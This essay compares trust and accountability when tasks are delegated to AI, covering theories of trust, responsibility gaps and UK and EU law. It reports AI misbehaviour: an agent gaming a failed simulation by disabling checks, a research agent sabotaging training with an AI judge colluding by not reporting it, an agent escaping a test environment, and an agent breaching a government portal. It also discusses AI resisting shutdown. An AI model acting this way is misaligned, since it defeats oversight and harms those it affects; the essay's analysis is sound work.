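Anyone who speaks of trusting machines has to say how that differs from relying on them. One answer is that a person who trusts a machine stops checking it. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) describe trust in layers. *Simple trust* is the willingness to rely on a system without seeking or processing further information about whether it can do the job. *Reflective trust* is the belief that the system is trustworthy. *Paradigmatic trust* combines the two.

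A customer who orders delivery by robot because it's raining, and never wonders whether the robot works, has simple trust. A customer who has studied the robot's record but still watches the camera feed has reflective trust. One who studied the record, was satisfied and now reads a book until the doorbell rings has both. The distinction fits grocery delivery well and helps explain the problem with simple trust on its own. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a patient who trusts a good medical system merely because it is convenient. The patient gets good advice this time, but would have trusted a bad system just as readily.

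However, on this approach Kant's neighbours did trust him once they stopped checking whether he was on time. Viehoff notes that C. Thi Nguyen, who also thinks of trust as an unquestioning attitude, accepts that people can trust a climbing rope or the ground under their feet. That may describe climbers fairly, but it gives the customer very little ground for complaint if the vehicle fails. The customer has learned that they stopped checking too soon, and nobody has betrayed them.

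Alon Jacovi and colleagues tie trust to a stated "contract" that the user trusts the system to keep. For the delivery, the terms might be that the bag reaches the right door by six, undamaged, and that the vehicle stays on permitted paths. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains that Jacovi and colleagues also separate two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system reasons and finding that its reasoning resembles a human's. Extrinsic trust comes from observing how the system behaves. An engineer might watch on a screen as the vehicle detects a child and slows down, but the customer will probably have to rely on the results of past trips.

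A contract is useful because it gives the customer specific terms to check for evidence and, if the eggs arrive broken, a specific term to complain about. But the delivery vehicle never agreed to any terms. Its failure shows that something went wrong, but whether anyone owes the customer a refund depends on the actual contract with the shop.

A list of terms also covers only what somebody thought to write down. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. The babysitter means well but has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her. Baier thinks normal people pick up such limits from cues. Nobody can assume that a machine will, so the customer would need a term about not forcing cyclists into the road, and probably many others.

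Philip Nickel, whose account Viehoff also discusses, puts more weight on what the machine ought to do. To trust a system is to give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its purpose. If it fails, its designer is to blame. On this account, the customer would want to know what the vehicle may decide for itself, such as when to cross a road, and could complain to the manufacturer if it decided badly.

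Simion and Kelp attach obligations to the AI system itself. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) describes these obligations as coming from the functions the system's designers intended and those it has acquired through a history of success. The customer would check the vehicle's design and record against what such vehicles are for, and could complain that it had failed in its obligations. It's hard to see what that adds to calling the vehicle faulty, since a clock that runs slow also fails to do what clocks are for, but hasn't wronged anybody.

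In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues accept that current AI has no goodwill or moral obligations. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, had called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" for that reason. Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in AI can be a separate concept from trust in people, as long as the two share a core. In both cases the trustor is vulnerable, and the trustee must be reliable and have something more. That extra element may be goodwill or a moral obligation in people, while in AI it is the values built into the system's design and use, including fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

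One of their examples is software that recognises skin cancer. Some of these programs rival doctors in tests but do significantly worse on dark skin. For the grocery delivery, the equivalent check is whether the vehicle detects wheelchair users and small children as well as it detects tall adults. The customer would also ask what happens to the camera footage, and could complain about the answer even if the groceries arrived on time.

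Some of what Zanotti and colleagues list is just reliability, properly measured. A program that misses cancers on dark skin fails under conditions it will certainly meet, and a good test would have revealed this. The camera footage supports their case better, since a vehicle could make every delivery perfectly while its owner sold film of people's front gardens. But their list still leaves unclear why a respectful privacy policy makes a vehicle worthy of trust, rather than just being a good thing to have.

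Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), make the same complaint about lists of criteria in general. They judge an AI system as part of the institution that uses it. The system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, it responds to the morally important facts of the decision, and there is public evidence of both. But they apply this only to AI that helps decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. A vehicle carrying groceries doesn't help make such decisions, so on this account it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and the customer can only check whether it works.

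Suppose, though, that the shop uses software to decide who gets a refund. If the software rejects a claim because of the customer's postcode, the customer can complain that it ignored what mattered, which was the missing bag. They can also complain if the shop has published nothing about how the software treats such claims. Both complaints seem fair, since the software judges the customer in a way that the vehicle does not.

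### What difference the answer makes

The dispute matters most for how firms and regulators describe AI systems. If Ryan is right, a shop should advertise its delivery vehicle as reliable and ask customers to trust the shop. If Zanotti and colleagues are right, the shop can advertise the vehicle as trustworthy, but then it has to show more than that the vehicle arrives on time. Calling the vehicle "trustworthy" may lead people to expect its software to have a conscience, while calling it "reliable" may let the firm publish its delivery times and nothing more.

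Replacing the word "trust" with "reliance" may not change much about how customers behave. Everett and colleagues report that people readily apply social expectations to machines, and that what people say about trust often differs from what they do. In one study across several cultures, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgments about as much after advice from either. Everett and colleagues also stress that people can trust a system more or less than it deserves.

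Both sides agree that the customer hands over a particular action and that the vehicle must be able to perform it. Every theory of trust that Ryan considers requires competence, and he requires it for reliability too. Zanotti and colleagues call reliability indispensable. An engineer testing whether the vehicle can stop on a wet slope with 5 kg on board therefore doesn't need to know which side is right. Calling the customer's decision "trust" also does little harm, as long as nobody concludes that the vehicle owes the customer anything.

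These theories are of little help to a cyclist whom the vehicle forces into the road, because the cyclist can't complain that somebody broke their trust.

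## How does accountability differ from trust?

The cyclist whom the vehicle forces into the road may still want someone to explain what happened and pay for the damaged bicycle. Whoever has to do so is accountable to the cyclist. Accountability is a relation between people or institutions, and it can exist whether or not anyone trusts the vehicle.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a person or body entitled to question the actor and pass judgment. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct and may face consequences. If the cyclist sues the shop, the shop is the actor and the court is the forum. The shop must explain why it sent the vehicle out at rush hour, the judge may reject the explanation, and the shop may have to pay.

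Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Bovens thinks it does, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. But the possibility is enough, so a shop that convinces the judge and pays nothing has still accounted for its conduct. The consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often can't punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people compensated.

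Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which people often confuse with it. A shop that publishes its vehicles' collision record is transparent, but it isn't accountable until a particular forum can question it about the record. Control covers any way of directing what somebody does. Orders and speed limits are forms of control, but neither makes anyone explain themselves.

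Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi build on this definition in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (2023). They argue that delegation logically comes before accountability, which counterbalances the power that the delegate receives. Accountability has three conditions: both sides recognise the forum's authority, the forum can interrogate the actor, and its scrutiny limits what the actor can do with the delegated power. Someone who answers only to themselves is therefore not accountable.

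Novelli and colleagues describe any accountability relation by answering seven questions: what for, about what, who, to whom, according to what, how, and what follows. Their example is a bank that uses AI in granting loans (what for). A program rates creditworthiness, but the bank (who) is accountable for the program (about what) to a customer (to whom), because the program's data were discriminatory (according to what). The customer asks for an explanation (how) and may get the decision revised (what follows).

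They also distinguish reactive accountability, which starts after something has happened, from proactive accountability, which sets standards and checks systems beforehand. They describe the proactive kind as a virtue that AI systems must acquire. This uses the word "accountability" too broadly, because a vehicle that meets a braking standard is well built but has no duty to explain anything to anybody. The people who must show a regulator that it meets the standard are accountable in Bovens's sense, and can be so before the first delivery.

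### Comparing the two relations

The table compares the customer's trust in the vehicle with the shop's accountability for using it.

| | Trust | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The customer and the vehicle | The shop and a forum, such as a court |
| What it is about | A delivery that the vehicle is to make | The shop's conduct, including its decision to send the vehicle |
| When it operates | Before and during the trip | Mostly afterwards, though the shop can anticipate it |
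| What it rests on | Evidence that the vehicle is able and likely to deliver | A duty to answer, for example under a law or contract |
| How it fails | The customer trusts a bad vehicle or rejects a good one | Nobody has to answer, or bad conduct has no consequences |

With a human courier, the trustee and the accountable actor can be the same person. The customer trusts the courier to bring the food, and the courier has to explain if it doesn't arrive. With a delivery vehicle, the customer trusts the vehicle, but only the shop or another human party can answer for a failed delivery. Trust and accountability are probably so easy to confuse because people learned both from dealing with other people, where one individual is often both trusted and accountable.

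The forum also does not have to be the party that delegated the task. A court can judge the shop in a case brought by a cyclist, even though neither the court nor the cyclist delegated anything to the shop.

Trust and accountability also concern different things, since the customer trusts the vehicle to bring dinner, while the shop is accountable for how it uses the vehicle. Suppose the shop tests the vehicle thoroughly and sends it out at a quiet hour, but a hidden fault in a new battery stops it halfway. The vehicle failed to do what the customer trusted it to do, but a forum might find that the shop did nothing wrong. Now suppose the shop sends out an untested vehicle in fog and dinner arrives on time. A regulator could still fine the shop for taking the risk, even though the customer got their dinner.

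### When one exists without the other

A manufacturer can be accountable for a system that nobody trusts. Suppose it tests a prototype delivery robot on a public pavement. An engineer walks beside the robot with a thumb on the stop button, and the manufacturer, which has ample insurance, has agreed in writing to pay for any injury. Accountability is about as complete as it can be, but nobody trusts the robot to make the delivery. The engineer is there because nobody knows whether it can, and would still be needed if the manufacturer doubled its insurance.

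People can also have good reason to trust software that nobody is accountable for. Suppose somebody releases a downloadable AI model under a pseudonym and then disappears. Thousands of people test it at sorting photographs and publish excellent results. A user who reads those results and lets the model sort ten years of holiday pictures overnight is trusting it with good reason. If it files pictures of Lisbon under Rome, the user has nobody to complain to.

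This second case is clear only while the user bears the loss. If a newspaper uses the same model to identify a suspect's face and prints the wrong person's picture, the newspaper may well have to answer for choosing to use the model. The model's maker is still unreachable. Someone can therefore be accountable even when the maker is not, but the deployer may have to answer for faults that it could not have found.

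### What a refund shows about the vehicle

A promise of compensation can change whether it is sensible to delegate without changing the vehicle at all. In the threshold calculation for the dinner party, the vehicle's 84% chance of success fell just short of the 85% it needed. Suppose the shop now offers compensation worth 20 for a failed delivery. The cost of failure falls from 30 to 10. With a successful delivery still worth 10 and walking to the shop worth 4, the threshold becomes

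$$\frac{10 + 4}{10 + 10} = 70\%$$

The customer should now place the order, although the vehicle is as likely to fail as before. If the compensation were worth 34, a failed delivery would leave the customer as well off as walking to the shop, so it would make sense to order from any vehicle with even a slight chance of arriving. A customer who took the decision to order as a sign of the vehicle's ability would have to conclude that even a vehicle that almost always fails is a good one.

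A guarantee offered in advance can still hint at the shop's ability, although a payment made after a failed delivery shows only that the shop could afford it. At an 84% success rate, paying 20 for every failure costs the shop an average of 3.2 per order, while at 50% it would cost 10, so a shop that expects its vehicles to fail half the time is less likely to make the offer. But the offer is evidence of what the shop believes, and the shop may be mistaken, or may have added 3.2 to the delivery charge. The record that the shop's belief is based on is better evidence.

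Compensation also works better for some losses than others. Money can replace a bag of pasta, but if the customer needed medicine at seven, a refund at nine doesn't undo the missed dose.

### Acting without fear of consequences

Accountability after an event can affect what happens before it because, as Bovens points out, many actors anticipate a forum's judgment and adjust their behaviour. A human courier tempted to ride through a red light knows that it could mean a fine or the loss of the job. The delivery vehicle has no job, so the prospect of losing one cannot affect how it drives.

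*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an "accountability asymmetry" between human delegates and AI systems. A human delegate acts knowing that they may face consequences, but when an AI system acts, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. The paper's main example is an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent could fix the underlying problem, or it could get the simulation to finish with misleading results by loosening the required precision or switching off the check that revealed the problem. A scientist who knowingly took either shortcut would be risking their career. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down the agent afterwards, but DeBardeleben counts this as engineering feedback, because the agent had no professional future to protect when it chose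 the shortcut.

Two recent papers also make Bryson's point that punishment doesn't affect AI systems as it affects people. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that blaming an artificial agent cannot replace holding those who make and deploy it accountable. Because punishment won't work, *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes basing trust in agents on cryptography. A digital signature would show which agent sent a message, and a "smart contract", a program that can release a payment when set conditions are met, would enforce the deal. Signatures would help a forum work out what happened, but they don't show that the agent can perform future tasks. If the smart contract withholds a payment, the loss ultimately falls on whoever owns the agent.

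The asymmetry removes a familiar reason for expecting good conduct from a stranger. A customer who knows nothing else about a courier knows that the courier would rather not go to prison, but the customer needs some other evidence that a vehicle will behave well. This doesn't show that AI systems behave worse than people. Fear of punishment is only one reason to behave well, and a vehicle that can't lose a job also can't be tempted by a bonus to run a red light. DeBardeleben himself expects many AI systems to outperform many humans on many tasks.

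DeBardeleben separates four things that people tend to treat as solutions to the same problem:

- *Alignment* acts on the model's behaviour. Training might make the vehicle give way to cyclists, but it doesn't give the vehicle a stake in the outcome.
- *Accountability* acts on a human being, by making that person's future depend on present decisions.
- *Liability* acts on the deployer or vendor. A shop that may have to pay has a reason to prevent harm, but it can only affect the vehicle through decisions about how to deploy it.
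- *Structural trust* acts on the operating setup. It limits what the system may do, and makes important actions reviewable and reversible.

DeBardeleben uses "accountability" for pressure on the individual who acts, whereas Bovens would also call a liable shop accountable. "Structural trust" is a set of controls, some of them forms of supervision, rather than a decision to leave a trustee alone. The controls include giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, testing changes where they can do no damage, and keeping records that nobody can alter.

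The main principle behind these controls is that the process that proposes an action should not be its only reviewer. For the grocery delivery, a separate system with its own sensors could block a road crossing that the vehicle's main software had chosen. Adding a second AI model may not be enough. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the agent because the judge shared its objection. DeBardeleben says his proposal reduces risk but does not prove that a system is trustworthy.

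He applies the same thinking to an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. He thinks saying that the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability, because people had set its goal, weakened its safeguards and relied on containment that failed.

### Could an AI system learn to fear sanctions?

Building AI systems that care about their own future might remove the asymmetry. A delivery vehicle that wanted to stay in service might avoid cyclists for the same reason a courier does. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle but gives two reasons against relying on it. First, most current systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and when an agent seems to persist between tasks, this is usually due to the software around the model. Second, and more importantly, a system with a strong wish to keep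 operating might respond to deterrence by resisting shutdown or hiding its defects.

Human employees also hide mistakes, and employers still punish them. But people already care about their jobs and their freedom, so the threat of punishment relies on an existing motive. With an AI system, somebody would first have to create that motive and then hope that detection was good enough to make honesty the better strategy. If a vehicle could stay in service longer by deleting its record of near misses, the shop would lose the evidence it needs to decide whether to keep using it.

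### Does accountability give people a reason to trust?

Many people would say that they trust machines largely because somebody is accountable for them, which would make trust and accountability less separate than they have looked so far. Most airline passengers know nothing about their plane's maintenance record. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, the computer scientist John Richards says that people don't routinely worry about food, aviation or medicines, because they trust a system that regulates these things and punishes safety breaches.

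In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) develop this into a theory of public trust in AI. They argue that most people are subject to AI systems they didn't choose, often without knowing it, like a pedestrian who meets a delivery vehicle on the pavement. The pedestrian doesn't have the expertise or time to assess every AI system that affects them, but they can trust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the means of enforcing them. Expert auditors would examine documents about each system, and authorities would visibly punish firms that broke the rules, because people would stop taking the rules seriously if rule-breakers went unpunished.

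Knowles and Richards think that explaining an AI system's inner workings to the public can reduce trust, because it suggests that people have to check the system themselves. They derive these claims from sociological theories of how people come to trust institutions, and do not measure whether enforcement raises trust in AI. Novelli and colleagues similarly assert that greater legal certainty about accountability increases trust.

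Winikoff (2018), in *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from an individual's perspective. He argues that one prerequisite for trust is recourse, a way to get compensation when a system harms someone. No system is perfect, but people can accept some failures if they have recourse. In The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust*, he calls his prerequisites "educated guesses" because nobody had yet tested them experimentally.

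Recourse matters in the threshold calculation because it reduces the loss from a failure, as the refund did. It makes an imperfect vehicle acceptable to more people without improving the vehicle. Winikoff lists verification as a separate prerequisite, so even in his account recourse doesn't replace testing. Recourse also doesn't always involve accountability. One model he suggests is New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which covers people for personal injury without their having to sue. An injured pedestrian could therefore receive money without anyone explaining or justifying what happened.

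The argument from regulation is harder to answer, because regulation can improve the vehicle as well as lessen the consequences of an accident. One reply is that the pedestrian who walks past without worrying trusts the regulator rather than the vehicle. Knowles and Richards come close to saying this, since they hold that the public need not trust individual AI systems at all. But the auditors in their account do need facts about each system. If the auditors never looked at the test results, the authorities could still punish firms after accidents, but the pedestrian would learn nothing from their approval about whether this vehicle could detect a person in the dark.

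According to this reply, the threat of punishment affects what a vehicle does only by changing what its deployer and manufacturer do. The threat of a fine might lead the shop to buy better sensors, avoid rush hour or cancel deliveries in fog. DeBardeleben draws the same conclusion about liability. He agrees that society should hold firms responsible for AI, as it does for autopilots and medical devices, but adds that this responsibility has to be reflected in the controls before the system acts. He distinguishes "who pays after failure" from the question of what stops a doubtful action from going ahead.

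The threat may not change the vehicle, for several reasons. Suppose a better sensor costs the shop £50,000 and would prevent one injury, for which a court would award £100,000. If the injured person has only a one in four chance of winning, the shop expects the sensor to save it £25,000, which is less than the sensor costs, so it may decide not to buy it. Winikoff worries about such cases because an individual who takes a multinational company to court faces a far more powerful opponent. The shop may also not know about the fault, or no available sensor may fix it. DeBardeleben argues that liability can make organisations more careful, but gives no data on how much.

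The reply is less convincing when the trustee is a person. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002), in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, argue that control can create trust by making a trustee more willing or more effective, though in some circumstances it makes the trustee less reliable. A courier who knows that the shop investigates every complaint may ride more carefully for that reason alone, which gives the customer better grounds for trust. Their *Trust and control* (2000) distinguishes control that influences a trustee to avoid mistakes from control that limits the damage after one. A fine can influence the courier but not the vehicle, though a remote operator with a stop button can still limit the damage the vehicle does.

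A customer who can't read a test report may still reasonably go by regulation, inferring from a strict licensing system that somebody competent has read the report. But that inference is only as reliable as the inspections behind it. Someone who has already seen the vehicle's results on wet evenings learns little more about its ability from hearing that the shop could be fined. If those results are bad, the possibility of a fine is no reason to expect better ones until the shop has changed something.

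Relying on a regulator also requires trust. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people who depend on control have to trust the controller, and perhaps the authorities behind it. The pedestrian trusts the regulator specifically to keep dangerous vehicles off the pavement. A regulator that has always done this well for cars may never have tested a delivery robot.

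## Who answers when a delegated action goes wrong?

Suppose the delivery vehicle's software keeps learning after the shop buys it. Over thousands of trips, it learns to pull out just behind passing cyclists because this saves a few seconds. Nobody programmed this behaviour or knew about it. Then a cyclist brakes and the vehicle hits the bicycle's back wheel. Everyone the cyclist asks can truthfully say they did not choose the manoeuvre.

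People normally blame somebody for an outcome only if that person knew what was happening and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that neither can be blamed in this way for what a learning machine does, because the manufacturer cannot predict its behavior and the operator cannot control it closely enough. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody is to blame.

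Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argued that Matthias had described only part of the problem. They distinguish:

- A culpability gap, where nobody meets the conditions for blame. The cyclist's case may be one.
- A moral accountability gap, where people can't explain what they were involved in. The shop's manager may want to give the cyclist an honest explanation but not understand the software well enough.
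- A public accountability gap, where citizens can't get an explanation from officials, for example because a council approved the vehicle on the strength of a risk score that nobody there can interpret.
- An active responsibility gap, where people don't realise that preventing harm is their job. The engineers may think that cyclists are the shop's concern, while the shop leaves them to the engineers.

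Compensation might satisfy the cyclist, but it would not help the manager explain anything. The active responsibility gap also exists before anyone gets hurt, so no remedy after the accident can close it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want designers to keep systems under "meaningful human control". The vehicle should respond to the reasons that matter to people, such as a cyclist's safety, and at least one person should understand what the vehicle can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

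### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people often blame somebody for a failure whether or not that person had much control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, a human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

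One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. Much of the blame fell on them, although years of automation had contributed to their lack of practice. Elish's historical cases show how an operator can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens.

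An operator can be at fault without being the only one at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly and that its software did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

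Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain of AI agents "merely to absorb liability". The grocery shop could do this by hiring one remote operator to watch forty vehicles. If the operator gets only one second's warning before the vehicle hits the cyclist, the incident form will name a person who never had control. Before blaming an operator, a court or employer should ask whether that person had the information, time and authority to change what happened.

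### People chose to deploy it

A common reply to Matthias is that the people who chose to use the machine remain answerable. Although the manufacturer could not foresee this particular manoeuvre, it knew that it was selling a vehicle whose behaviour it could not fully predict, and the shop knew that it was sending such a vehicle out among cyclists. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose beside a playground is still responsible if it bites a child, even if they didn't know which child it would bite. DeBardeleben notes that organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and what evidence to keep.

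This reply is better at showing who should explain and pay than at showing who deserves blame. If both firms tested the vehicle thoroughly and watched for bad habits, it would be unfair to call them reckless. But it can still be fair to make them compensate the cyclist, because they chose to create the risk and earned money from it. Lawyers call a duty to pay without fault "strict liability". Such a duty leaves some of Matthias's gap open, since there may still be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a tyre bursts on a well-maintained bus.

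Courts can often hold the deployer liable under ordinary law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

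Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

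The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was unusually simple. One company ran both the website and the chatbot, the conversation was on record, and the chatbot only gave advice. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine does something the law has always treated as a human act, such as driving.

### Who is the driver when nobody is driving?

Traffic law mostly punishes drivers. If a shop uses a self-driving van and the van speeds past a school, there may be nobody to prosecute. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with this by moving accountability along with the driving.

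To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. This closely resembles the definition of trust as delegation without supervision. Safely means to "an acceptably safe standard", and legally means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a vehicle can pass without being perfect.

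A vehicle passes only for particular places and circumstances, which the government must specify when authorising the vehicle. For example, passing for motorways in dry weather does not qualify a van for a foggy high street.

The transport minister must also publish safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In a draft for consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a standard equal to such drivers rather than above them. This is still higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low, while industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

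Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a person or company generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. A public register must name it, so an injured cyclist can look up who is responsible. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Other penalties include fines and notices requiring redress. For journeys with nobody on board ready to take over, a licensed operator must also be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

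Some cars will have a person in the driving seat who could take control but isn't driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the "user-in-charge" and grants them immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives. If the car speeds while the user-in-charge reads a newspaper, they have not committed an offence. The table shows the limits of this immunity.

| Situation | Is the user-in-charge immune? |
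|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | Yes |
| The user takes over and cannot avoid an offence that the car's earlier driving caused | Yes, if the user then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would |
| The user is drunk or has no licence | No, because the immunity covers the driving and not the driver's condition or qualifications |
| The user ignores a demand to take over, and an offence follows once the time allowed has run out | No, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |
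| The user parks illegally and walks away, or doesn't pay a toll | No |
| The user tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to | No |

The demand to take over could easily create a moral crumple zone, because someone who has been reading may have to take control when driving is most difficult. The Act therefore requires rules to ensure that the user can notice the demand and has enough time to respond while the car keeps driving safely. The car must also cope if nobody responds. Whether this protects users will depend partly on how much time they get, and the Act gives no figure for this.

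Victims can be compensated despite immunity from prosecution. Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer generally pays for an accident that an insured vehicle caused while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The 2024 Act also keeps learning from an accident separate from deciding who is at fault. The minister must appoint inspectors to find out what caused an incident, with powers to demand information, search premises and seize evidence. Establishing blame or liability is "no part of" their purpose. This division is sensible because engineers may be more open with someone who isn't preparing a case against them, though the victim will need another body to decide who is at fault.

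Most of this is not yet in force. The official text, updated to 12 June 2026, marks the self-driving test, the authorised entity and the user's immunity as "prospective". Two smaller changes took effect on 1 January 2026, extending existing offences to cover tampering with vehicle software and installing unsuitable software. Most of the part on permits for passenger services followed on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, firms will be able to market a vehicle as "self-driving" only if the government has listed or authorised it. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

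London's first robotaxis, which Wayve runs with Uber, still have a human driver because the law requires one in cars licensed as private hire vehicles (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The new permit route was unused in September. Fully driverless passenger services had not launched by October (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*). The government will grant the permits, but only if Transport for London consents. The person in the driving seat cannot rely on the immunity until it takes effect.

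### European rules for makers and users

European Union law covers many kinds of AI system besides those in vehicles, and divides the duties between those who make a system and those who use it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. If a grocery chain in Tallinn uses such software to rank applicants for courier jobs, the company that developed the software is its provider, and the chain is its deployer.

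The provider must manage the software's risks, test it, document how it works and write instructions for the deployer. It must also design the software to keep logs and allow human oversight, and it must report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which makes it harder to hire someone just to take the blame. If the chain sells the software under its own name or substantially modifies it, it also takes on the provider's duties. A rejected applicant can ask the chain to explain the software's role in the decision, which addresses the moral accountability gap.

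The AI Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm should therefore check which date applies to its system before assuming these duties already bind it.

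The AI Act mainly sets out what firms must do, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a product injures someone. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules from 1985. Under both the old and new rules, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

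The new directive makes several changes that would help the cyclist if the accident happened in Tallinn:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software that somebody supplies outside a business is exempt.
- A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise later from software under its control, including its failure to supply a needed safety update.
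- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it doesn't comply.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the injured person shows that it is likely.

These changes weaken the excuse that the vehicle learned the faulty behaviour after it left the factory. They don't remove it, because a manufacturer can still generally escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Manufacturers of learning systems may well try this defence.

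The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone misled about an airfare would have to use other law. It is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, and a claim against a shop that merely uses a robot would normally fall under national negligence law. The directive doesn't apply to an accident in Cambourne, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

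### The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI had both built and deployed the agent, so there was little doubt about which company should answer for what happened. The harder questions were when OpenAI would tell those affected and who could make the company explain.

In the first, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal on 19 June and retrieved data that were not public. The portal held statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal also had a security weakness. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

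The research task did not call for breaking into anything. People routinely assign research tasks without forbidding hacking, because a human researcher would already know not to do it.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency did not notice the message until the next day. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

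Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that disclosure of the breach had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government set up a taskforce, and its agencies carried out a rapid review. The government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

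The government also had to explain its actions. In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister responsible gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response, which showed delays on both sides. OpenAI had to answer for the agent, but parliament could also ask why an official inbox went unread and how the warning moved through the government.

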